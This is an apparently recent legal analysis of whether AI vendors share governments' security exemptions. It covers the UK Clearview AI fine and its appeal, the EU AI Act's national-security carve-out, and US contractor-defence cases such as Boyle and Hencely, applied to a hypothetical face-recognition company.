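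International law can extend a state's immunity to a "separate entity", even a private one, that exercises the state's sovereign authority. The Upper Tribunal found no legal authority for extending it to a company that sells a service independently on commercial terms and is neither the state's servant nor its agent. Clearview did not claim to be either, and such a claim would have been hard to reconcile with its argument that it was separate from its customers and could not know what they did with the results. Some of those customers were private contractors, but the First-tier Tribunal had treated them all as governments. The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview had to prove that these contractors exercised sovereign authority, and that it had not done so. Even a law that exempts only the state therefore needs a test for when a company is acting as the state.

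The ICO's barrister gave an example that supports the state-only position better than anything about foreign relations. In it, Clearview works for a British police force. Article 2(2)(d) would exempt the police from the GDPR, but the rules that implement the Law Enforcement Directive would govern them instead. Clearview is not a "competent authority" under those rules, so if it could share the exemption from the GDPR, its own processing would escape both sets of rules. The judges did not need to decide the point, though they agreed that Clearview's approach could produce surprising results. The same problem can arise wherever a legislature exempts a public body from a general law and writes a special one for it. The special law names the public body, so a vendor that shares the exemption may not be bound by the special law's duties.

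### Before the Court of Appeal

The October 2025 ruling established only that the ICO had the power to act. The judges sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law and whether the fine was right. On 19 December 2025 they gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, and its judgment still appears to be pending as of early December.

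The Clearview appeal may not settle much about vendors. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) takes the three grounds of appeal from Privacy International's written argument, which is an opponent's account of Clearview's case. Clearview denies that it monitors anybody's behaviour in Britain and that its processing relates to its customers' monitoring. It also argues that the processing falls outside the GDPR because it is part of a service to foreign states. The court needs to decide that last argument only if it finds that Clearview does no monitoring itself but that its processing does relate to its customers' monitoring. If it finds that Clearview monitors people, the appeal fails. If it accepts both of Clearview's points about monitoring, the fine falls for lack of territorial reach, whoever the customers are.

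The Upper Tribunal held that Clearview monitors people, just as a security camera monitors a street whether or not anyone watches the film. If the Court of Appeal agrees, the reading of Article 2(2)(a) will stand without a higher court having tested it. In *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*, Crane (2026), writing for the barristers' chambers that represent both Clearview and the regulator, describes the appeal as one about territory. Privacy International says that Clearview does not claim any state's immunity for its own activities, so the company has already given up the boldest version of the vendor's claim.

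### Does the AI Act contradict the EU Court?

The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for security, whoever supplies them. Vogiatzoglou writes on Verfassungsblog that this "arguably" goes against the case law, because *La Quadrature du Net* confined the national security exemption to purely governmental activity and the Act disregards that distinction. The Court's case law ranks with the treaties as EU primary law, above any regulation, so a future judgment could bring the Act's scope back into line. Vogiatzoglou also describes the clause as a response to the Court. In 2021 the member states tried to put almost the same words into a draft ePrivacy Regulation, which never became law.

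Defenders of the Act can reply that a legislature may choose the scope of its own statute. The EU treaties limit what the EU may regulate, but *La Quadrature du Net* does not oblige the EU to regulate everything up to that limit. The Upper Tribunal's reasoning helps this reply. The judges rejected Clearview's reading of the GDPR because they saw no sign that legislators had decided to shield companies beyond what international law required. The AI Act contains such a sign, in the phrase "regardless of the type of entity".

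The strength of the reply depends on what the Court was interpreting in 2020. Its readings of the treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights bind the legislature, but its reading of a directive settles only what that directive means, and legislators can write the next law differently. The finding that telephone companies came under EU law was mostly a reading of the ePrivacy Directive's scope. The Court did interpret the treaties when it held that a national security purpose cannot make EU law inapplicable. But it was answering states that wanted to avoid a law that otherwise applied to them, and there is no such law to avoid if the AI Act's own terms do not cover a vendor.

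For these reasons, the reply seems stronger on the part of Article 2(3) that excludes systems by purpose. Vogiatzoglou's objection has more force against the sentence on competences, which protects the member states' powers whatever type of entity they entrust with security tasks. A regulation cannot enlarge the powers the treaties leave to the states. If a government cited that sentence to argue that its vendor's work lay entirely outside EU law, including the GDPR, the argument would probably fail, as similar arguments from Britain and France did in 2020.

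Legislators also have less freedom over personal data than over AI products. The Charter guarantees a right to the protection of personal data, and the treaties require the EU to make rules for it. Neither contains a right to have face-search software tested before sale. An amendment exempting security vendors from the GDPR would face a much more serious challenge than Article 2(3) does.

The EU Court reads security exemptions strictly, so it may still interpret "exclusively" in the Act narrowly. Until a case reaches the Court, the Commission and national authorities enforce the limits of the exemption, and Vogiatzoglou expects their approaches to differ from country to country.

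The state-only position is therefore stronger as a proposal for what the EU should do than as a claim about what it must do. The 2020 judgments show that EU law can bind companies involved in security work and still leave governments able to respond to serious threats. The Clearview ruling shows that judges can separate a vendor's processing from its customer's without much difficulty, at least when the vendor built its product before finding customers. The ruling offers less guidance on a company that builds a tool to an agency's specification and has no other use for it.

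### What an exempt vendor still owes

A vendor exempt from the AI Act must still follow the GDPR when it processes personal data that the GDPR covers. Its duties depend on its role. A controller, which decides why and how data is processed, has most of the duties. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, must mainly keep the data secure, keep records and follow the controller's instructions.

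Suppose the face-search company sells a special version of its software to an intelligence service. It probably gathered the photographs for training the software itself, which makes it their controller. The duties that follow are the ones the ICO accused Clearview of breaching:

- The company needs a lawful basis for using the pictures, and a further justification for biometric data that can identify people.
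- It must tell people that it holds their data, even when it collected the pictures from somebody else.
- It must answer requests to see, correct or delete data, and deal with objections.
- It must assess the risks to people before it starts any high-risk processing.

The GDPR also restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone, which the ICO included in its findings against Clearview.

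For the searches, the working arrangement between the company and the service matters more than the contract's title. If the company runs searches against a gallery it built, it is in Clearview's position. The First-tier Tribunal held that Clearview and its customers were joint controllers of each search, because Clearview set the purposes for which customers could use the service. If the company installs the software on the service's own machines and never sees the gallery, the searches are the service's processing and Article 2(2)(a) exempts them. The company has no duties for those searches but remains responsible for its training data.

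It is uncertain whether the exemption covers a company whose analysts search the service's own photographs on the service's instructions. On Vogiatzoglou's reading, the GDPR applies when a private actor subject to EU law is involved. The Latvian judgment supports this reading, since it limits the exemption to processing by state authorities. A government could answer that the analysts are in effect the service's agents, and no EU judgment has yet dealt with that arrangement.

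Verfassungsblog's exception for systems that process only the data of people outside the EU holds for many foreign vendors, but Article 3(1) of the GDPR covers companies established in the EU wherever the people in their data live. A Dutch company that trained a watchlist tool on the faces of people in Mali would still have to give them the GDPR's protections. The GDPR would not apply to a vendor's software that detects tanks in satellite pictures, because it processes no personal data.

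The GDPR's duties do not replace those of the AI Act. The GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and to build data protection into their systems, but it does not make a vendor write technical documentation for an AI regulator, register the system, or test how often it confuses one face with another before selling it. A company could collect every training photograph lawfully, include too few of some groups, and sell a system that misidentifies people in those groups. The man the intelligence service detained by mistake could ask the company whether it held his picture, and claim compensation if it had processed his data unlawfully. But he could not use the GDPR to make the company show how the software performed on faces like his.

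National law can also limit what he learns. Article 23 of the GDPR lets a member state restrict rights such as notice, access and deletion when this is necessary and proportionate to protect national security. Under such a restriction, the company might lawfully refuse to tell him that the service was looking for him. This is more precise than exempting the company, because the company still needs a lawful basis and the regulator can still investigate. It also answers the ministries' worry about secrecy, because a vendor can keep an operation secret from the public while still having to obey the law.

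Enforcement is the weak point of exempting only the state. More than four years after the ICO fined Clearview, which had no office in Britain, the courts are still deciding whether the ICO had the power to do so. Regulators also need to know that a vendor exists. Privacy International could complain to the ICO about Clearview in 2021 because journalists had already written about the company. A vendor that serves a single intelligence agency and doesn't advertise could breach the same rules for years before anyone outside the agency asked about it.

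## The case for protecting vendors only when the government directed them

Clearview built its database before any officer asked it for a search, so the British judges could easily separate the company's work from its customers'. A company that builds what an agency has ordered is harder to separate from the agency. American courts have dealt with that problem since 1940 by letting a contractor share the government's protection only for what the government validly ordered. None of the leading cases is about AI, but they set out fairly precisely what a vendor has to prove.

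### Acting within valid orders

The rule began with a construction company that the US government hired to redirect the Missouri River and improve navigation. The company built dikes as its contract specified, and the river washed away almost 100 acres of a nearby farm. The owners, the Yearsleys, accepted that the government had authorised and directed all the work, but sued the company. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the company was not liable because the government had the legal right to flood the land and had passed that right on by contract, and the company had followed the government's instructions.

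In *GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), Justice Kagan of the U.S. Supreme Court restated the limits of this defence. A contractor is liable if it went beyond its instructions or if the government had no lawful power to give them. In an 1804 case, a naval captain who seized a Danish ship on orders from the Secretary of the Navy had to pay the ship's owner because the orders went further than Congress allowed. By the same logic, a vendor that ran an unlawful search because an agency told it to could not rely on the agency's instruction.

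In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court rejected a contractor's argument that it shared the government's immunity because it was doing the government's work. The Navy had hired Campbell-Ewald, an advertising company, to run a recruiting campaign by text message, and had approved messages only to people who had agreed to receive them. José Gomez said he had never agreed. The Court denied immunity because Gomez accused the company of breaking both federal law and the Navy's explicit instructions.

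GEO Group, the detention company, made a narrower version of the same claim. At its centre in Aurora, Colorado, it required immigration detainees to clean the common areas without pay and punished refusal with up to 72 hours in solitary confinement. It offered $1 a day for other work, such as cooking and laundry. Alejandro Menocal, a former detainee, sued on behalf of the others under a federal ban on forced labour and Colorado's law on unjust enrichment. GEO replied that the immigration agency had authorised both policies by contract. The trial judge found no instruction in the contract to adopt the policies, which GEO had developed itself.

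The Supreme Court considered only whether GEO could appeal against that finding before a trial, and in February 2026 all nine justices agreed that it could not. Kagan, writing for seven of them, reasoned that *Yearsley* protects a contractor only because it acted lawfully, so *Yearsley* provides a defence and not immunity from suit. She added that the government's own immunity does not pass to its agents or contractors. The US government had supported the detainees against its own contractor on this point. A contractor can still appeal before trial if the trial judge and the appeal court both accept that the question is unusually difficult and important.

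### Who chose the escape hatch

The Missouri River company performed a service, whereas the leading case on products concerns David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot who survived a crash off Virginia Beach in April 1983 but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, a division of United Technologies, arguing that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure, and because other equipment blocked the handle. A jury awarded him $725,000 under Virginia law, but an appeal court overturned the verdict.

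In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), five of the nine justices adopted the government contractor defence, although no statute provided for one. Justice Antonin Scalia drew its outline from the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence but not for their policy judgments. Choosing a military design is such a judgment, because officials may give up some safety for combat effectiveness. If state law could make a manufacturer pay for a design that the government chose, the manufacturer would either refuse to build it or raise its price. The government would then bear the cost of a judgment that the Act was meant to protect. Federal interests therefore displace state law, an effect that lawyers call preemption, but only where the two seriously conflict. Under *Boyle* a manufacturer of military equipment escapes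 liability for a design defect on three conditions:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to those specifications.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Scalia explained that requiring specifications, and equipment that conforms to them, ensures that a government officer, and not just the contractor, considered the feature that caused the harm. Without the warning requirement, he wrote, a manufacturer would have a reason to hide a risk, because reporting it might lose the contract and hiding it would lose nothing.

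Two of his examples are useful for software. If a procurement officer orders ordinary helicopters by model number, and they happen to have hatches that open outwards, the government has no real interest in that feature and the manufacturer stays liable. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, a state can still require the manufacturer to add a safety feature, because the manufacturer can meet both the contract and the state's requirement.

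The Court also rejected a stricter rule that another appeals court had adopted. That rule would have protected a contractor only if it had played little or no part in the design, or had warned the government of the risks and of safer alternatives and received clear permission to go ahead. Scalia thought the rule would discourage contractors from helping with designs, and that officials can make a genuine judgment about a design someone else drew up. This matters a great deal for AI vendors, since they will usually have done nearly all the design.

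Justice William Brennan, in dissent, feared that approval might amount to "a rubber stamp from a federal procurement officer" who had not noticed the defect or lacked the expertise to see it. He pointed out that contractors had campaigned for years for a law giving them such a defence, and Congress had not passed one. He also thought the defence would reach any product made to order for the government, including a public building whose lift cable snapped. Scalia's answer to the first objection depends on how strictly courts apply the words "reasonably precise". If they accept vague specifications, or approvals given without thought, the defence protects decisions that no official made.

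### The rule for war zones and its end

Judges later applied *Boyle* to far more than designs. *Covering the Contractors* (2017), a history by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the government's growing reliance on contractors for services in the three decades after *Boyle*, especially in Iraq and Afghanistan. Injured people sued some of those contractors, which sought a defence that covered maintenance, security and interrogation as well as equipment.

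Contractors found protection in another exception to the Federal Tort Claims Act, which preserves the government's immunity for the combatant activities of its forces in wartime. In *Saleh v. Titan Corp.* (2009), a suit by Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, a federal appeals court in Washington held that this exception also displaced state-law claims against contractors integrated into combatant activities over which the military kept command authority. (A separate Abu Ghraib suit, against the contractor CACI, relied on international law instead.) The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and the Carolinas, adopted the same test in 2014, and lawyers now call the doctrine battlefield preemption. On this view, any state-law claim conflicted with the federal interest in combat, so it didn't matter whether the contractor had followed its orders.

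Merrick Garland, then a judge on the Washington court, dissented in *Saleh*, arguing that *Boyle* could not protect a contractor from the consequences of breaking federal policy. Seventeen years later, the U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on his dissent in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026).

On Veterans Day 2016, Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative working at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, set off a suicide vest near a crowd gathering for a race. The attack killed five people and wounded 17. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist who had tried to question him, suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries. Nayeb worked for a subcontractor of Fluor, which provided logistics on the base. The military required its contractors to hire Afghans wherever possible, and had itself cleared Nayeb, knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. But it required Fluor to keep workers like him in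 constant view when they were away from their work sites. The Army's investigation found that Fluor had let him borrow tools he did not need, which he used to build the bomb, and had relied on a sign-out sheet instead of an escort. Nayeb walked around the base unnoticed for nearly an hour.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The trial court ruled for Fluor without a trial, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the ruling under battlefield preemption. On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court set aside the Fourth Circuit's decision by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no constitutional provision, statute or precedent displaced state law for conduct "neither ordered nor authorized by the Federal Government". He reasoned that even if the federal interest in combat can displace state law, a conflict arises only when a suit challenges the military's own decisions.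 The Court compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner example in *Boyle*. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans and run the base's logistics, but had not told it to leave Nayeb unsupervised, so Fluor could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law.

The majority also rejected the government's proposed rule, which would have barred claims arising from combatant activities whenever the contractor was acting within the scope of its contract. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the justices also held that the federal government's exclusive power to wage war does not displace every state-law claim from a war zone. *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the result as a change from a categorical rule to an inquiry into specific conduct. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit without deciding whether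 Fluor had been negligent.

### What a trial would reveal

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, relied on the Constitution instead of defending battlefield preemption. The Constitution gives the power to make war to Congress and the President and denies it to the states. In his view, state law therefore has no place in a claim so closely tied to decisions about how to fight. Federal law might allow Hencely some remedy, but Alito left that question open because nobody had raised it.

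His practical objections are most relevant to security vendors. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which is immune from the suit. To do that, Fluor would have to attack the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base, and it might demand sensitive documents and question commanders under oath. The government could stop this only by invoking the state secrets privilege, which it is reluctant to do. Contractors might also start weighing a commander's instructions against what a jury could think years later.

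Thomas's partial answer was that the Fourth Circuit had found a court could decide Hencely's claims without judging whether the military had acted reasonably, because the Army's own rules set the standard that Fluor had failed to meet. That works when a contractor has broken clear written instructions and a published government investigation has found that it did. It would work less well in a suit over a secret face-search tool, where the instructions might be classified.

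The difficulty is worse for a defence based on government direction than for the alternatives, because that defence makes the government's instructions the main evidence in the case. A court would not need to know what the intelligence service had ordered if the law exempted all security work, whoever did it. Nor would it need to know if the law exempted only the state, since the company would then answer for its product even if the service had ordered the fault. In *Jeppesen*, the Ninth Circuit explained that a court may also rule for a defendant when the state secrets privilege keeps out evidence that would give it a valid defence. The face-search company could therefore win without anyone establishing in open court that the service had ordered anything.

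This is a serious drawback, but it affects only some cases. Test results for software that the company also sells to shops reveal little, so secrecy threatens the trial mainly when the company says that the service asked for the feature that caused the harm.

### Testing the face-search company against *Boyle*

Suppose the intelligence service is American, and the man it wrongly detained sues the company under a state's product liability law, claiming the software was defective. The defence in *Boyle* probably applies even if the service is a civilian agency, although the opinion referred to military equipment. Brennan read the defence as covering any federal purchase made to order, and Alito observed in *Hencely* that the analysis in *Boyle* would have been the same if a civilian agency had bought the helicopter. The outcome then depends on the defence's three conditions. In *The Dual-Use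 AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, argue that each condition is harder for an AI system to satisfy.

#### Who specified behaviour that the software learned?

An official can check an engineer's drawing of an escape hatch to see which way the hatch opens. But nobody draws the part of a face-search system that determines whether two photographs show the same person. The company collects pairs of photographs, and a training program adjusts millions of numbers until the software separates faces well enough. If the photographs included few older women, the software will probably misidentify older women more often, though no official, and very likely nobody at the company, decided that it should.

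The contract will usually specify results instead. It might require the software to search a certain number of faces per second, find a known person 98 times in 100, and keep false matches below a set rate. Koesters and Lemons note that specifications for AI tend to be "functional rather than technical". A functional specification is much like the cooling capacity required of the air conditioner. The service asked for a level of performance and left the method to the company, so a state could require the company to use balanced training data without contradicting the contract.

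The company might reply that its specification could not be more precise, because the service tested and accepted one particular file, which fixes every number in the system. But Scalia imposed the condition to ensure that an official had considered the feature in question. An official who accepts a file of numbers that no human can read has not considered how the software treats older women. If accepting the file met the condition, the government would ordinarily buy AI with the kind of rubber-stamp approval Brennan described.

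A vendor could still satisfy the condition by giving the service a description of its photograph sources, the error rates for each group, and a choice between a wider training set and an earlier delivery date to approve. If the service chose the earlier date, an official would have made the kind of trade-off that *Boyle* protects. This would hold even if the company wrote all the documents, because the Court accepted that officials can adopt a contractor's design as their own.

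The match threshold is the clearest example. With a low threshold, the service finds more foreign agents but also gets more false matches, and weighing one against the other is security work. A company that set the threshold on the service's orders therefore has a good defence to a claim about it.

Even very large contracts can lack specifications. Skubisz-Gonzalez (2025), in *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor practice?*, discusses the US Army's contract, worth up to $21.88 billion, for the IVAS headset, which adds digital images to what a soldier sees. The Army judged the headset solely by whether soldiers accepted it, yet a 2022 Defense Department audit found that the product description contained no measure of their acceptance. Microsoft began the project, and in April 2025 Anduril, a defence technology company, took over the contract and the software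 while Microsoft kept supplying hardware. If the headset failed in the field, each company could blame the other's part, and neither might have a precise specification to cite.

#### Does buying an off-the-shelf model count as approval?

A service that buys the version a company sells to shops usually has not directed its design. Like the officer who orders helicopters by model number, it chose among finished products and had no say in their features, even if it compared several carefully. *Hencely* repeated that state law generally still applies to stock models, and the same goes for defects that the government's specifications don't address.

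A customised product still contains parts of the standard one. Suppose the company follows detailed instructions to adapt its standard software to the service's blurred night-time pictures. If the adaptation caused the false match, the company may have a defence. If a weakness already in the standard version caused it, the company probably has none, unless an official knew of the weakness and agreed to keep it. Experts might be able to identify the cause by running the same photograph through both versions, provided the company has kept the old one.

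This treatment of stock models would leave many AI vendors without a defence, because much of their business is selling one general system to many customers. A vendor that sold the same system to a shop would have to answer to a customer whom the software wrongly identified as a thief. The government's decision to buy a copy is no reason to treat the defect differently, even if the service asked for the standard version because it was cheaper and better tested.

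#### What does it mean for the software to conform?

Unlike a hatch, which either matches its drawing or does not, an AI system meets its specification only on average. Suppose the contract allows one false match in every million comparisons and the service's gallery holds 100,000 faces. A search for someone not in the gallery then has about a one in ten chance of producing a false match. After 10,000 such searches, the service would have roughly 1,000 false matches from software that still met its specification.

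If the man was one of those 1,000, his claim against the company is weak. The service accepted a stated error rate because it wanted a tool that worked, and he suffered the kind of error it had accepted. He may have a better complaint against the officers who detained him based on a single match.

His position changes if the errors fall unevenly. If one comparison in ten involves people from his ethnic group, and the software's false match rate is 5.5 in a million for them and 0.5 in a million for everyone else, the average is still exactly one in a million. The software meets the specification, but people from his group are eleven times as likely to be wrongly matched. Because the specification gives only an average, nobody in government approved that difference, and the company remains open to a claim.

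He would still have to show that the defect caused his own detention. If the error rate had been within the contract's limit, about four out of five of the false matches in his group would not have happened. That could be enough in an ordinary American civil case, where he needs to prove only that the defect more likely than not caused his harm. But he can make this argument only if someone measured the error rates for his group.

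#### Who answers for a later update?

Vendors often replace AI systems after delivering them. If the service approved one version in January and the company installed another in June, the approval covers the June version only to the extent that the feature at issue stayed the same. Retraining a model can change how the software responds to any face, so the company should then assume that it has lost the defence until the service has examined the new version.

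The company might point to a contract clause requiring regular updates. That argument is difficult after *Hencely*, where the military had required Fluor to employ and supervise Afghan workers but Fluor was still answerable for how it did so. Similarly, an instruction to update the software leaves the content of each update to the company. But if the company offered an update that corrected the fault and the service declined to install it, the service decided to keep the old version.

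A vendor that wants to keep its defence also has a reason to leave an approved system alone, even when it knows how to improve it. Quick re-approval would reduce this problem, but it would also make it less likely that an official had thought about the change. A contract could avoid some of this by approving a fixed set of tests in advance, with results reported for each group, and letting the vendor install any version that passed. The service would then have approved the limits on the software's behaviour, whichever version was running.

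#### What if the company knew about the error rate?

If the company knew that its software made far more false matches for some groups, and the service did not, the company loses the defence by not disclosing this, even if the specifications were precise and the software met them. This duty to warn is the plainest part of *Boyle* and probably the most useful for AI, because, as Koesters and Lemons observe, the contractor usually understands an AI system's failure modes better than its government customer does.

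It is less clear how specific the warning must be. Some AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and known weaknesses. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* explains that these serve mainly as evidence in a dispute. A card that reports a weakness may show that a business should have known the model was unsuitable for the product it built. The face-search company could likewise use a card to prove that the service knew about the error rate when it bought the software. A general statement that accuracy may vary would not help the company much, because it would not identify which people the software confuses.

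Software also raises a question that the helicopter did not, which is whether the company should warn the service about problems it discovers after delivery. It may find a problem a year later, too late to affect the decision to buy, but the service still decides every day whether to keep using the tool. Scalia wanted officials to have the information relevant to their decisions, and on that reasoning the company ought to warn them as soon as it knows.

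However, the condition covers only dangers that the supplier knew about. A company that never measured error rates by group has nothing to disclose and might keep the defence, while a competitor that ran the tests and concealed the results would lose it. Although the condition in *Boyle* removes the incentive to hide known risks, it leaves suppliers some incentive not to test for them.

### When the company's own analysts run the searches

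*Boyle* applies to equipment. If the service sends photographs to the company and the company's analysts search them, the *Yearsley* defence and *Hencely* are more relevant. The service might require two analysts to confirm each match before anyone reports it. If the company, short of staff, used only one, and that analyst's mistake led to the man's detention, the company would be in much the same position as Fluor, which ignored its written instructions. If two analysts did confirm the match by the prescribed method, the company could say that it did what the government asked.

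In the many cases between these, the service gave no instruction. It may have asked for matches within an hour and left the company to decide how to train its analysts and check their work. After *Hencely*, the company is responsible for those choices. The law firm Wiley reads the two 2026 decisions this way in *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* (2026), concluding that contractors are protected when they follow the government's directions but open to liability when they rely on their own judgment. A sensible vendor would therefore ask for more written instructions. If officials gave those instructions real thought, this would help the man as well, because he or a court could find out who had decided what.

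### Can a company claim an official's immunity?

Much of this scheme could be undone if vendors can claim qualified immunity, a question that remains unresolved. Qualified immunity protects government officials from suits for damages unless they violated a right that the law had already clearly established. It can protect an official who broke the law, and unlike the *Yearsley* defence it allows an immediate appeal. Alito, concurring in *GEO*, quoted an earlier description of it as covering "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law".

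The Supreme Court has allowed some private defendants, but not others, to claim qualified immunity. In *Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) it refused the immunity to guards at a privately run prison, partly because a company that competes for contracts already has reasons to avoid both lawsuits and timid staff. In *Filarsky v. Delia* (2012) it allowed a private lawyer hired by a city to help with an internal investigation to claim it. Filarsky worked alone alongside public employees and under their direction, whereas the prison company ran an institution with little supervision.

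The face-search company does not fit either case neatly. Like the prison company, it competes for customers, but its analysts might work at desks in the agency's offices. In a footnote to his *GEO* opinion, Alito wrote that contractors can generally claim qualified immunity, but that the U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether a corporation can. He noted that one federal appeals court had considered such claims. He added that if corporations can never claim qualified immunity, the argument for letting them appeal early under *Yearsley* would be stronger, so the two questions may come back to the Court together.

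The immunity is a defence to claims that someone violated constitutional or other federal rights, not to ordinary product liability claims under state law. It would therefore matter more for the company's work with the police, since a federal statute lets people sue those who violate their rights while acting under state authority. If corporate vendors could claim the immunity in those suits, it would protect them for their own choices, which no official had ordered, unless an earlier case had clearly condemned such choices. A new technology has few earlier cases, so the immunity would be broadest where courts had the least experience with the systems.

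### Duties that apply before anyone is harmed

The American cases decide who pays after an injury. They do not settle whether a vendor must test, document or register its software before selling it to a security agency. A legislature could reasonably answer that question in several ways while limiting the defence to vendors the government directed.

In *Hencely*, the U.S. Supreme Court stated that states can regulate federal contractors on the same terms as any private company unless a statute provides otherwise. It relied on *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* (1943), in which Pennsylvania applied its milk price rules to a company supplying soldiers on an army base during the Second World War. The company objected that only Congress may raise and support armies. The justices replied that Congress could exempt the company but had not done so. Alito's dissent in *Hencely* noted that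 milk prices at an American base are far removed from security in a war zone. Testing rules for an intelligence tool fall somewhere between the two. Still, contractors in American law normally follow ordinary rules until a legislature releases them. Congress has explicitly released some, including those who carried out atomic weapons tests, and it has given sellers of approved anti-terrorism technology separate protection under the SAFETY Act.

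One could extend the middle position to these earlier duties by releasing a vendor only from those that the agency directed it to disregard. Scalia's air conditioner example suggests how that would work. A duty to measure error rates by group rarely contradicts an intelligence service's orders, so the company would have to meet it. A duty to list the product in a public register might contradict an order to keep its existence secret, in which case the order would prevail. This exemption would be narrower than Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which removes all the duties for a system sold exclusively for security. It would also be harder to administer, because somebody would have to see each secret order to know whether it excused the vendor.

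The liability rule would not be enough by itself. It applies only when an injured person sues, and the man the intelligence service detained may never learn that an AI system picked him out, or which company made it. A vendor that expects no lawsuits has little reason to collect the written approvals and warnings it would need to defend itself. Damages also come too late to spare anyone a detention that better testing would have prevented.

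But earlier duties would make the defence work better. Documents written before the sale would show whether an official had approved the training data or merely accepted a finished product. Most importantly, a duty to test would address the weakness in the warning condition, because a vendor that had to measure its error rates for each group could no longer benefit from not knowing them. If it failed to report those rates to the service, it would lose the defence.

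## Drawing the line between security, policing and commercial work

An exemption for security work is hard to limit to that work when a vendor has many kinds of customer. The EU tries to separate the face-search company's three sales by purpose, while Britain names the public bodies involved and Illinois looks at the contract behind the work. Colorado included a contract exemption in its 2024 AI law but left it out of the replacement two years later.

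### When a system changes purpose

Suppose the intelligence service lends its face-search tool to the police for one evening to look for a pickpocket in a crowd. Recital 24 of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) covers temporary as well as permanent changes of purpose, so the police, not the vendor, must make the tool comply while they have it.

The police could hardly do that in one evening. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which also interpret Article 2(3), add that a borrower may rely on a tool that already complies, but only after verifying that it does. A tool made only for intelligence services may come with no documents to check. The high-risk duties will be another obstacle once they apply. Under the Act as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026),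 a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the EU database must not use it, and exempt tools don't have to be registered.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for finding certain victims and missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes, which do not include pickpocketing.

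Moving in the other direction is much easier, because the Act does not apply when the intelligence service uses the version made for shops, whoever does the searching. The Commission says, for example, that when an intelligence agency tasks a private operator with live identification to gather intelligence, that work falls outside the Act. The Act would therefore not cover the face-search company's own analysts while they ran searches for the service.

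If the company offers one system for both purposes, selling it to an intelligence service does not exempt the system from the rules. In a Commission example close to the company's own business, a firm that offers remote face identification for law enforcement and national security is the provider of a dual-use system and must make it comply. This rule is easier to enforce because a regulator need not know that the intelligence service is a customer. The sale to the police or the shops is enough to bring the system under the Act. The service also benefits, since it receives a tool that the company had to test for its other customers.

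The company could respond by selling two versions, but neither the recital nor the guidelines explain how different they must be. The Act takes a system's intended purpose from the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so the company writes most of the evidence of that purpose. It could put the same matching engine into two products and market one only for security. The Act's wording probably favours the company, because a system is more than its engine and two products can share a part, though a regulator might object that this is one system with two labels.

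Even so, the company would gain little from the second label. It must test the engine before it sells the police version, and the results hold for the security version as long as the engine is identical. Only the changes it made for the intelligence service, such as extra training on blurred night-time pictures, fall outside the Act. That is a problem for the man whom the service wrongly detained, because new errors are most likely to come from those changes.

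If the company sells a system to the intelligence service first and to the police later, the Act should still apply to the police sale. The company could argue that "placing on the market" means the *first* time a provider makes a system available in the EU, which happened in the exempt sale. But the Act also applies when a provider supplies a system to a deployer for first use, and the police are a new deployer.

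### Security or policing?

Purpose is harder to establish when one body does both security and police work. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, also investigates crimes. Under the Commission's guidelines, the exemption depends on what a body is doing with the system, regardless of the type of body. The Act covers preventing, detecting and prosecuting crime, as well as protecting public security. Road safety and the running of the courts are not matters of national security either, and EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex, the border agency, must follow the Act. On this reading, the DGSI must follow the Act when it prepares a prosecution but not when it tracks a foreign agent.

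Terrorism can be treated as a matter of national security or of policing. The EU Court includes terrorist activities in its definition of national security, while the AI Act lists terrorism among the crimes for which police may use live face recognition under a judge's supervision. A search for the same bomber could therefore need a judge's approval or be exempt from the Act, depending on how the government describes the operation. The guidelines contain no test for choosing between the two descriptions.

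Critics expect governments to classify their use of AI in whichever way suits them. EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), a guest article by the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan, warns that authorities could put a protest under AI surveillance and cite national security to avoid the rules on policing. If the Commission's guidelines are right, this would usually be unlawful, because keeping order at a demonstration is a matter of public security, not national security. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU Court has the final say.

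Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* quotes Irina Orssich of the Commission's AI Office, who said that member states may adopt stricter rules than the Act but not looser ones, although national enforcement leaves "a tiny bit of margin in practice". A government can avoid the Act without adopting looser rules by misusing the national security label to claim that the Act never applied. There is also little enforcement to test such claims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that no authority had announced any action under the Act's bans about a year after they took effect.

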